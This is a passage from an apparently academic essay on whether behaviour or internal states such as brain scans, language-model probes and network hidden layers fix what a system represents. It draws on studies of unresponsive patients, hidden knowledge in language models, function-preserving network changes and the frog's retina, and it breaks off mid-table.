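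However, the boy's rejection of "fis" is itself behaviour, and without it the adults would not have known how he took the two words. So the case shows that pronunciation is not the criterion of what a child hears, but it doesn't rule out behaviour as a whole. The difference may even have been present in his pronunciation. According to *Reevaluating the classification of pediatric speech sound disorders*, instruments can detect consistent differences between sounds that listeners transcribe identically. A child whose "s" and "sh" both sound like "s" to adults may be making two slightly different sounds. Whether two responses are the same therefore depends partly on how finely we measure them.

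### Patients who follow commands without moving

Some people with severe brain injuries make no visible response when a doctor asks them to move. Researchers can instead ask them to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine visiting their home. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* explains that functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in the brain, can show whether a patient's brain responds to these instructions as healthy volunteers' brains do. Such a response requires more than a reaction to speech, which also occurs in patients who show no evidence of conscious processing.

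Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, collected results for 353 adults from six centres. Staff tested each patient at the bedside on a standard scale. Within a week of that test, they looked for responses to commands using fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. The bedside examiners did not know the results of the brain tests.

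| Result at the bedside | Patients | Followed commands on a brain test |
|---|---|---|
| No observable response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Observable response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

The 60 patients in the first row seem to have understood an instruction, remembered it and carried it out in their imagination, sometimes for minutes, with no sign visible at the bedside. Imagining a game of tennis is a response, as a behaviourist might say, but not an outward one. Someone who counts brain activity as behaviour is therefore no longer inferring content from outward responses alone.

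The 25% figure is uncertain. The proportion ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which recruited different patients and used different tasks. The fMRI and EEG results also agreed hardly more than chance, perhaps because patients' awareness fluctuates or because the two methods measure different things. But the collapse argument only requires some of the 60 results to be genuine. Bodien and colleagues note that the centres designed their analyses to avoid false positives, even if that meant missing patients who could follow commands.

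An internal measurement can be as bad a criterion of understanding as an outward response. The second row shows that the brain tests detected no response in 69 of the 112 patients who responded to commands at the bedside. If brain activity were the criterion, we would have to say that these 69 patients did not understand commands to which they had visibly responded.

### Answers that a language model never gives

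Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for a similar gap in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They asked each model about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and added the correct one if the model had not given it. They then compared several ways of scoring the answers. The measure of a score's success, $K$, is the proportion of pairs, each made up of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

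$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{number of correct answers} \times \text{number of incorrect answers}}$$

One score Gekhman and colleagues used was the probability that the model would produce the answer when asked the question. For another, they showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability that the model would reply "True". For the internal score, they used a probe that they had trained on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones by the model's activations.

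The following scores are for Google's Gemma model on the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
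| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma usually answered "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones.

The probe outperformed the output-based scores for every model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Meta's Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the model gave no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and had less than a 1% chance of producing the reference answer, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

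Part of this gap is between two kinds of behaviour, as it was for the boy with the fish. A model can often recognise a correct answer that it would rarely produce, which is why the probability of "True" was the best of the output scores. The rest of the gap is harder to interpret. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as knowledge that an internal score reveals better than any possible output score, but they tested only three output scores, and a better question might have drawn out more of this information. The probe also gave "Volvo Buses" a score below one half, so it ranked the correct answer above the others without classifying it as correct. Moreover, a probe can find information that the model never uses. The results are good evidence that some information about which answers are correct does not reach the outputs, but weaker evidence that Gemma took Volvo Buses to be the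 maker.

### Ryle's reply

Gilbert Ryle would not have identified a belief with any single response. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Ryle held that words like "know" and "believe" stand for dispositions to do many different kinds of things. Glass is brittle even if nothing ever hits it, and in the same way the guest may have taken the host's remark as a reproach even if nobody ever asks. If $c$ stands for the circumstances, a more plausible criterion is that a system takes two stimuli in the same way exactly when

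$$P(I(s_1), c) = P(I(s_2), c) \quad \text{for every } c$$

This handles the cases of the guest, the passenger and the boy who said "fis", because the right question would reveal how each of them took the stimulus. It might also handle the unresponsive patients. A behaviourist can say that a paralysed person who wants to move is disposed to move *if able*, and that a patient who understands a command would obey it if a surgeon repaired the damaged nerves.

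It is hard to say which circumstances count. After a thorough enough repair, even a patient who now understands nothing would obey the command. We therefore have to consider only repairs that restore production and leave interpretation unchanged, which means we must already be able to tell production from interpretation. An interpretationist like Dennett, who denies that there is any further fact about content, could use the best overall interpretation of the patient to choose which circumstances count. But then responses would fix content only with the help of an interpreter's judgement about which responses matter.

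The X-worlders present a further problem because they keep quiet out of conviction, not nerve damage. To say how they would behave if they stopped caring about their ideals, a behaviourist has to use another mental term. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists can escape this circle by using a method from functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects. The method defines several mental terms together and replaces each with a variable. For instance, there is a state $x$ and a state $y$ such that dark clouds normally cause $x$, and $x$ and $y$ together normally cause a person to take an umbrella. This describes a belief about rain and a desire to stay dry without using the words "belief" or "desire".

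Behaviourists can use the device only if they are willing to refer to the causes of behavioural dispositions. Schlosser still regards behaviourism as untenable. A behaviourist who does refer to these causes has largely conceded the collapse argument, because the account now places internal states between stimulus and response. These states cause responses only *normally*, so an error in producing a response need not be a misinterpretation.

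### Users inside the system

Some philosophers think that responses help to determine content as well as reveal it. Certain monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, describes these calls using Ruth Millikan's distinction between the producer of a representation, here the monkey that calls, and its consumer, the monkey that reacts. On this account, the consumer's behaviour determines what the call represents. The call is true when that behaviour would help the monkey to survive.

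A consumer can still respond wrongly to a representation without changing its content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories, which include Millikan's, make content depend at least partly on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. If a monkey hears a leopard alarm and falls out of the tree, the alarm still represents the same thing. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* applies the same scheme to representations that pass between mechanisms inside one organism, so the consumer need not be a whole animal. When an unresponsive patient is told to picture a game of tennis, the mechanisms behind imagination might use a representation of that command even though no muscle moves. Use can therefore help to fix content without any outward response.

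In version A, only the connections to the outputs use the hidden pattern. If the network's job is to label animals, a fault that crosses those connections stops it from doing that job, but (1, 0) can still stand for birds. If the network has no job, it is hard to decide whether production has gone wrong or (1, 0) now stands for fish. The decision would be easier in a larger network, where (1, 0) might also help to predict whether an animal has feathers. If those predictions were still correct after the fault, we would have a reason to think that production had gone wrong.

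### Responses as evidence

The collapse argument defeats behaviourist inference when that inference treats responses as the criterion of content. It does not show that responses are bad evidence, since we often learn about causes from their effects. In a later blog post, Downes himself defends measuring responses. He argues that educational technology cannot react to mental processes that nobody can detect, and that we cannot accurately map these processes in the brain.

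How good the evidence is depends on how production works. Let $h_1$ be the hypothesis that a patient understands a command, $h_2$ the hypothesis that the patient does not, and $r$ the response. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{\Pr(h_1 \mid r)}{\Pr(h_2 \mid r)} = \frac{\Pr(h_1)}{\Pr(h_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(r \mid h_1)}{\Pr(r \mid h_2)}$$

Suppose that healthy adults fail to squeeze a doctor's hand on request 5% of the time if they understand the request and 95% of the time if they do not. A failure then divides the odds that a person understands by 19. A completely paralysed patient will fail whether or not they understand, so their failure leaves the odds unchanged.

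By the same calculation, a negative brain test may be only weak evidence that a patient does not understand commands. In Bodien and colleagues' study, 62% of the patients who responded to commands at the bedside tested negative. If the same is true of unresponsive patients who understand commands, and 95% of those who do not understand test negative, then a negative result reduces the odds of understanding by only about a third, while a positive result multiplies them by 7.6.

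Anyone who infers content from responses relies on assumptions about how a system produces them, and these may be wrong for an unfamiliar system. We would usually take a thousand wrong answers as strong evidence that a system doesn't know the right one, because we assume it would eventually produce the right answer if it knew it. Gekhman and colleagues' results give us reason to doubt that assumption.

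## How identical behaviour can hide different representations

Even if an experimenter has recorded a system's response to every possible input, and knows that no slip or paralysis has distorted any response, the responses might still leave open what the system represents. We can check whether they establish the claim that the system represents X by trying to describe a second system that responds identically to every input but does not represent X. If there is one, the responses alone cannot establish the claim, and anyone who makes it needs another reason to think the first system differs from the second in this respect.

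### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

The mathematician Edward Moore studied a simple form of this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the state and the input together determine the next state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and watch the outputs, but cannot open the machine.

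Two lamps could each have one button but different mechanisms inside. The first contains a switch with two states, off and on, and each press flips it. The second contains a wheel with four positions, numbered 0 to 3. Each press moves the wheel forward by one, and from 3 it returns to 0. The second lamp is on when the wheel is in position 1 or 3. If both start off, the lamps behave identically after any number of presses. But the wheel is in different positions after one press and after three, while the switch is in the same state. Pressing the button and watching the light therefore can't show whether a lamp counts presses in fours.

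Moore also proved that behaviour determines something about a machine's inside. If a machine can get from any of its states to any other, then only one of the machines that behave exactly like it has the fewest states, ignoring the states' names. For the lamp, this is the model with the switch. Any machine that behaves like the lamp must therefore distinguish odd numbers of presses from even ones, but nobody can tell from outside whether it makes further distinctions.

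Even this result assumes complete knowledge of the machine's behaviour, which no finite experiment can provide. Moore showed that for any machine and any experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in a later experiment. A third lamp might work like the others until the millionth press and then stay off.

### A list of every conversation

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that talks like an intelligent person but looks up its replies in a list. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one of them always replies sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. Each time the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations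 that begin with everything typed so far, picks one, and types the next sentence.

Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows is its programmers'. If Aunt Bertha mentions her cat and twenty minutes later says she must feed it, one belief may explain both remarks. But the machine would make them only because a programmer wrote them into the same conversation.

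Block's machine is the opposite case to Putnam's X-worlders, who are in pain but hide it. The machine shows the usual behaviour without the mental state. Ryle's appeal to what a system would do in other circumstances does not help, since the machine would reply sensibly whatever the judge typed. Block accepts that Martians who behaved like humans but processed information differently could be intelligent. His argument requires only that at least one way of producing the behaviour does not count as intelligent.

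One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, explains its lack of intelligence. If so, the machine is not a case of intelligent behaviour from an unintelligent source. The size of the list also limits what the example can show. If the judge makes only ten remarks, choosing each from a million sentences, there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of remarks, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. The machine only has to be possible in principle for Block to refute the claim that sensible replies guarantee intelligence, but the example gives us little reason to suspect that anyone we actually talk to is reading from a list.

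### Anderson's theorem

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what happens when someone imagines a letter turning upright. Some thought the mind uses something like a picture, and others thought it uses something like a list of statements about the letter's shape. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute, because systems with different representations can behave identically if they also process those representations differently.

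Anderson divides a theory of this kind into three processes. An encoding process $E$ turns a stimulus $S$ into an internal representation, a process $T$ transforms this into another representation, and a decoding process $D$ turns the result into a response. Now take a one-to-one function $f$ that translates the old representations into new ones, and whose inverse $f^{-1}$ translates them back. A rival theory can use the new representations if it has these processes, where $J$ is any new representation:

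$$E^*(S)=f(E(S)),\qquad T^*(J)=f\big(T(f^{-1}(J))\big),\qquad D^*(J)=D(f^{-1}(J))$$

Each $f^{-1}$ undoes the $f$ before it, so $D^*(T^*(E^*(S)))=D(T(E(S)))$, and the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. If corresponding steps also take the same time, the theories predict the same reaction times.

For example, one calculator might store the numbers 4 and 8, multiply them, and show 32. Another might store their base-2 logarithms, 2 and 3, add these to get 5, and show 2⁵ = 32. Here $f$ is the logarithm. If the second calculator followed the formula for $T^*$ literally, it would convert the logarithms back, multiply, and take the logarithm again, but addition gives the same result in one step. As Anderson points out, the theorem proves only that some compensating process exists, and the simplest one may be much simpler than the one the formula describes.

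Cooper and Shepard (1973) showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. People took longer when the tilt was greater. On a picture theory, the mind might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotate the grid a little at a time until it is upright, and compare it with a stored letter. On Anderson's rival theory, the mind stores a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths and angles, and the letter's overall tilt. It then reduces the number for the tilt a little at a time. Anderson thinks that supposing a number changes slowly is no more arbitrary than supposing a picture turns slowly.

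The theorem requires the new representation to keep every distinction the old one made. A list that left out the leg of an R could not replace the picture, because R and P would then have the same list. The new representation may make extra distinctions, as the lamp with the wheel does, but in the imagery dispute each theory can mimic the other, so both represent the same shape, just as both calculators represent 4 and 8. The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for claims about the vehicle, such as the claim that it is like a picture. The claim that people represent the letter's shape may be true on both theories.

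Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. According to Hayes-Roth, it is a mistake to assume that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories, or that a theory of statements deserves equal credence merely because it can account for data that support images.

Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, objects to the inference even though he had argued that images consist of statements. He calls two theories weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same internal steps. Suppose one theory simply calculates reaction times from an equation, while in the other the reaction time corresponds to the number of operations the mind performs. Pylyshyn says psychologists would prefer the second even if both predicted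 the same times. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reports that he considers such "relative complexity evidence" the principal way to test computational theories.

With pencil-and-paper methods, multiplying two $n$-digit numbers takes roughly $n^2$ steps, while adding them takes roughly $n$. If a calculator's response time grew with the square of the number of digits, we would suspect that it was multiplying. A calculator that added logarithms could produce the same times by pausing, but our only reason to assume the pauses would be to fit the data.

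Anderson accepts that a theory becomes implausible if it relies on many such devices, so the disagreement is partly about how far plausibility can help us choose between theories. He doubts that it can help much, because the considerations conflict. A single code for pictures and words would be simpler, but separate codes for visual, verbal and abstract information would be more efficient. He thought that only decisive physiological evidence could show what form the representations take, and that nobody had any. In an artificial network, by contrast, we can record every internal state.

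### Versions B, C and D of the four-animal network

The four-animal network can have different hidden patterns and still give the same responses. Version B adds a third hidden unit to version A, with weights of +3 from robin and salmon and −3 from canary and trout. The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so the outputs stay the same for every input. But the hidden pattern for robin becomes (1, 0, 3), for canary (1, 0, −3) and for salmon (0, 1, 3). Judging by the distance between patterns, we would conclude that version A groups the robin with the canary and that version B groups it with the salmon.

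We might dismiss the third unit because the rest of the system ignores the information it carries, so silencing it would change nothing. Version C avoids this objection by changing a unit that the outputs do use. It multiplies the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divides its outgoing weight by 10, so the two changes cancel out. With the canary input on, the first hidden unit has an activation of 10, and the "bird" output is 10 × 0.1 = 1, as before.

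The effect on distances is clearest when an experimenter switches on robin and salmon together. In version A the hidden pattern is (1, 1), which is 1 away from both the pattern for robin alone and the pattern for salmon alone. In version C it is (10, 1), which is 1 away from robin and 10 away from salmon. Someone who measured only version C might conclude that the network represents the pair as mostly a robin, although both networks turn on "bird" and "fish" equally.

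Version D keeps version A's hidden layer but crosses the connections to the outputs, like the fault described earlier. All the hidden patterns and the distances between them are the same as in version A, but all the answers are different.

| Version | Robin | Canary | Salmon | Distance, robin to canary | Distance, robin to salmon | Output for robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | bird |
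| B | (1, 0, 3) | (1, 0, −3) | (0, 1, 3) | 6 | 1.41 | bird |
| C | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 10.05 | bird |
| D | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.41 | fish |

Version A's answers cannot establish that its hidden layer represents a robin as more like a canary than like a salmon, because version B gives the same answers and its hidden layer does not represent them that way. The answers do establish a weaker claim, that the hidden layer distinguishes birds from fish. The outputs depend only on the hidden pattern, so any network that gives different outputs for birds and fish must have different hidden patterns for them.

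### How much freedom the hidden layer has

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much the hidden layer can vary in networks like these, with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Let the matrix $W_1$ contain the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, and let $W_2$ contain the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. An input $x$ produces the hidden pattern $h=W_1x$ and the output $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. In version A,

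$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network's behaviour depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. If $Q$ is any invertible matrix, we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)=W_2W_1$$

Every hidden pattern changes from $h$ to $Qh$ but no output changes, so this is a function-preserving change. If $Q$ multiplies the first unit's activation by 10 and leaves the second unit's alone, version A becomes version C.

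No such $Q$ produces version B, because its third unit carries information that is missing from version A's hidden layer. Braun and colleagues cover such cases by dividing the variation in the input into three kinds: variation that matters for the task, variation that occurs in the training data but does not matter for the task, and variation that never occurs. The third unit in version B responds to a difference of the second kind, which separates robin and salmon from canary and trout. A network can carry such differences into its hidden layer as long as they do not affect the outputs.

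Braun and colleagues distinguish four classes of solution. All have the lowest possible error on the training data, and three also minimise a second quantity. In the table, $X$ is the matrix of training inputs, and $\lVert M\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix $M$. The similarity of two hidden patterns is the sum of the products of their corresponding activations, one of the measures used in representational similarity analysis.

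| Class of solution | What it also minimises | Does the training data fix the similarities between hidden patterns? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | no |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, the size of the overall function | no |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$, hidden activations and outgoing weights | yes |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2$, all the weights | yes |

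In the first two classes, the hidden layer can take almost any form. For a task in which a network had to place items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden patterns in the shape of an elephant. In the last two classes, the hidden patterns can still rotate or reflect together, but the similarities between them stay the same. Braun and colleagues call these similarities task-specific, and those in the first two classes task-agnostic.

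In the four-animal network the last two classes coincide, because exactly one input is on at a time. The squared weights sum to 6 in version A, 42 in version B and about 203 in version C. We get the smallest possible sum, about 5.7, by reducing version A's incoming weights to 0.84 and raising its outgoing weights to 1.19. The robin is then at distance 0 from the canary and 1.19 from the salmon, so the distances have the same proportions as in version A.

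### Which kinds of robustness constrain the inside

These networks can cope well with new or noisy inputs without a well-organised hidden layer. If the robin input is 1.1 instead of 1, the "bird" output is 1.1 in versions A, B and C. Braun and colleagues show that the expected error from noisy inputs depends only on the size of the overall function $W_2W_1$, so least-squares solutions minimise it even when the similarities between their hidden representations are task-agnostic. Error on new inputs also depends only on the overall function, so doing well on them does not constrain the hidden layer either.

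Noise in the weights is different, because it disturbs the two layers separately. Suppose that one outgoing weight is too high by 0.1. In version A, this may raise the "bird" output for a canary from 1 to 1.1. In version C, it may raise the weight from 0.1 to 0.2, and since the hidden unit's activation is 10, the output doubles to 2. In version B, the third unit may start to leak into the "bird" output, adding 0.3 for a robin and subtracting 0.3 for a canary. Large hidden activations amplify errors in the outgoing weights, and large outgoing weights amplify errors in the incoming ones. For suitably scaled noise and $P$ training examples, the expected error is

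$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2+c\right)$$

where $c$ does not depend on the choice of solution. The rest is exactly what minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise. So a network that is as robust as possible to noise in its weights must have task-specific similarities. A network that is only fairly robust has more freedom. If version C used a factor of 1.1 instead of 10, its squared weights would add up to only 6.2.

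Most networks are nonlinear, and nobody has a full description of their solutions. Braun and colleagues therefore experimented on a network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Each hidden unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The researchers adjusted the weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out in a grid, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. This shows how little the labels constrain the hidden layer. However, the outputs that determine the labels could change, and so could the labels for new images.

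Some changes to such a network preserve its function exactly. An experimenter can add a unit whose output goes unused, as in version B, rescale a unit by a positive factor, as in version C, or duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. Braun and colleagues used such changes to produce similarities that no longer reflected the digits. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, as the theory of linear networks would suggest. Networks with duplicate units lost accuracy more slowly than the other two kinds because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

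Large language models allow similar changes. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) describes a method called QuaRot, which rotates a model's activation patterns and adjusts the neighbouring weights to compensate. Researchers can use a function-preserving change like this to test a measurement, by measuring some property of the hidden layer before and after the change. Since the inputs and outputs stay the same, any difference between the two results must come from how the network happens to arrange its activations. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) warns that this problem affects every method that relies on distances between hidden activations.

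### When behaviour does constrain the final layer

For some models, exactly equal behaviour leaves room for nothing more drastic than a matrix like $Q$. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that choose among many labels, such as image classifiers and language models, whose labels are the possible next words or parts of words. The model turns an input $x$ into a final hidden pattern $f(x)$ and has a vector $g(y)$ for each label $y$. It gives the label the probability

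$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

The dot stands for multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. If we compare each label with a reference label $y_0$, the denominators cancel:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

If a second model assigns each label the same probability as the first model does for every input, the left-hand side is the same for both models. Suppose their final layers each have $M$ units. If $M$ of the first model's difference vectors $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, we have enough equations to calculate the first model's hidden pattern from the second's. The solution is $f(x)=Af'(x)$, where $f'(x)$ is the second model's hidden pattern and the matrix $A$ is the same for every input. A similar condition on the hidden patterns guarantees that $A$ is invertible.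 Nielsen and colleagues call the two conditions together the diversity condition.

The condition excludes unused units like the one in version B, because the difference vectors would not extend in that unit's direction. Language models can easily satisfy it. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 labels and roughly a thousand units in its final layer. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) derives a similar result under comparable assumptions and uses it to decide which probes to apply. If a linear probe can recover a variable from the final layer of one model, every model of this kind with the same behaviour has some linear probe that can recover it from its final layer. So a claim that the final layer carries a variable linearly passes the check. A claim about distances may still fail, because $A$ can stretch the activation space as version C does.

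In practice we never find two separately trained models with exactly equal probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less about the models' representations. Two models might, for example, name the four animals, each with two units in its final layer. Each model places the animals' hidden patterns at four equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The vector for each animal's name points in the same direction as that animal's hidden pattern but has length 10.

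| Model | Right | Top | Left | Bottom | Chance of calling a robin a canary | Chance of calling a robin a salmon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | robin | canary | salmon | trout | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| Second | robin | salmon | canary | trout | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |

Both models give the correct name a probability of about 0.9999. In the first, the robin is next to the canary and opposite the salmon. In the second, it is next to the salmon and opposite the canary. No matrix $A$ can turn one arrangement into the other, because a matrix sends opposite points to opposite points. The arrangements affect the outputs only through the tiny probabilities of wrong answers. If we lengthen the name vectors, these probabilities shrink towards zero while the hidden patterns stay the same. So two models' behaviour, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, can become as close as we like without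 their hidden patterns becoming more alike.

Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and found that some performed similarly well but had very different final layers. They define another measure of closeness, based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, which is more sensitive to small probabilities. Models that are close by this measure must have similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations.

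Earlier layers are harder to constrain because more processing separates them from the outputs. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that a hidden layer is nearly fixed, up to changes such as rotation that preserve distances, if the rest of the network neither stretches nor squashes small differences too much. Version B breaks this condition because its third unit has no effect on the output. Version C satisfies it less well because it shrinks differences in one unit to a tenth of their size. The condition is hard to test in a real network.

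### Two networks that draw the same skull

The rival versions so far are artificial, except for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that acquired the same behaviour in different ways. Each network takes the position of a point in an image and outputs the colour at that point, so the full image, a skull, shows everything the network does. The first network evolved on the website Picbreeder, where visitors repeatedly chose images they liked and the site bred new networks from their choices. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layers, with random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, and its picture looks identical to the first network's.

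Because the inputs are positions, Kumar and colleagues could also draw the activity of every hidden unit as an image. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden layers contain irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the evolved network, some weights changed the height of the mouth and one made the skull wink. In the trained network, varying a weight produced meaningless distortions.

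A matrix like $Q$ can make an orderly hidden layer look disorderly, so a suitable rotation might reveal order in the trained network. Kumar and colleagues tested this by looking along the directions in which the hidden activity varied most, and by changing the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still appeared disorganised in both tests, and the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways.

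The conclusion that the evolved network "knows" the skull is symmetric goes further than the evidence, since resemblance alone does not give a state its content. The weight changes do show that the evolved network uses much of the same machinery to draw both sides of the face. This could affect later behaviour, because a network that uses one mechanism for both eyes should learn more easily to draw a face with larger eyes. A transfer test might therefore reveal a difference that is not visible in the finished pictures.

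Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similarly disorganised insides. They report that GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when it involved chickens, ducks and geese. They add that such failures are harder to find in newer models, and that their absence would not show that the insides have improved. The skulls support this last point, but for the same reason, good answers from a newer model are no evidence that its insides are disorganised.

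### What learning favours

A rival network is a serious alternative only if the system could plausibly have become like it. Braun and colleagues describe every solution that exists, without considering how a network might reach it. They note that gradient descent often reaches some solutions rather than others even when it isn't designed to, and their digit network developed task-specific similarities when they trained it from small initial weights. They had to alter it deliberately to produce the elephants. But ordinary training produced the disorganised skull network and the dissimilar CIFAR-10 classifiers.

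Knowing how a network was trained can therefore rule out some rivals but not others. Developers often add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights during training. If they did so here, we have good reason to dismiss version B, because removing its third unit would reduce that sum from 42 to 6 without affecting any output. But we couldn't dismiss a version of A whose hidden layer we have rotated by 45° on the same grounds, since the rotation leaves the sum at 6. The hidden pattern would then be about (0.71, 0.71) for both birds and (−0.71, 0.71) for both fish. The distances between patterns would be the same as in version A, but the second hidden unit, which in version A is active only for fish, would be equally active for all four animals.

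## Reading content from what single units detect

Versions A and B can be told apart by recordings from inside the network, but not by their answers. The oldest way to infer content from such recordings is to find out what makes each unit active, one at a time. On the detection account of content, a unit represents the feature it responds to, so the first hidden unit in version A, which is active only for birds, represents birds. Such a unit is a feature detector, and so can be a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed combination of activity across several units.

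### Finding what drives a unit

To find out what a unit detects, a researcher records its activity for a range of stimuli and guesses what feature the stimuli that activate it most have in common. The researcher then tests this guess on new stimuli, including some that share the suspected feature and little else, and some that lack it but are otherwise similar. If the unit responds only when the feature is present, the researcher describes the feature and takes it to be the unit's content.

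Finding out what a single unit detects is a discrimination test on part of the system, and it leaves the same kind of doubt as a test on the whole. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, points out that a picture of a natural scene on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex. That result alone doesn't show whether the area detects images on screens, scenes, complex patterns or simple edges. Neuroscientists usually choose between such descriptions by breaking the stimulus into simpler elements and testing each one.

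Researchers do not always agree on what a brain area detects. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues proposed that an area on the underside of the brain specialises in faces, because it responded more strongly to them than to other objects. Isabel Gauthier and colleagues then found that the same area responded when car experts looked at cars and bird-watchers looked at birds. They proposed that it handles whatever a person is expert at telling apart. Most people are expert at telling faces apart, so the original results fitted both proposals.

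An encoding model can help to separate features that usually occur together. It is an equation that predicts a unit's activity $r$ from several features of the situation at once:

$$r = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \varepsilon$$

Here $x_1$ might be 1 for a face and 0 for anything else, $x_2$ might measure the viewer's expertise, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activity that the model does not predict. If the data include cars seen by experts and by novices, fitting the equation shows how much each feature contributes when the other stays the same. But, as Poldrack notes, the model may leave out the true feature. For example, an encoding model of Clever Hans that included only the numbers in each sum would have missed the questioner's posture.

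### The frog's retina

Before 1959, physiologists had mostly tested the frog's optic nerve with small spots of light. Some fibres fired when the spot appeared, some when it disappeared, and some both times. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) suspected that these findings were true but misleading, because a spot has an edge, a size and a curvature as well as a brightness. So they showed the frog as many kinds of stimuli as they could, including things it would eat and things it would flee from. They put a grey aluminium hemisphere in front of the frog's eye and moved objects around inside it with a magnet on the outside, while recording from single fibres.

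Almost all the fibres fell into four groups. A fibre's receptive field is the region in which a stimulus can affect it, and the table gives the field's approximate width as an angle at the eye.

| Group | What makes the fibre fire | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|
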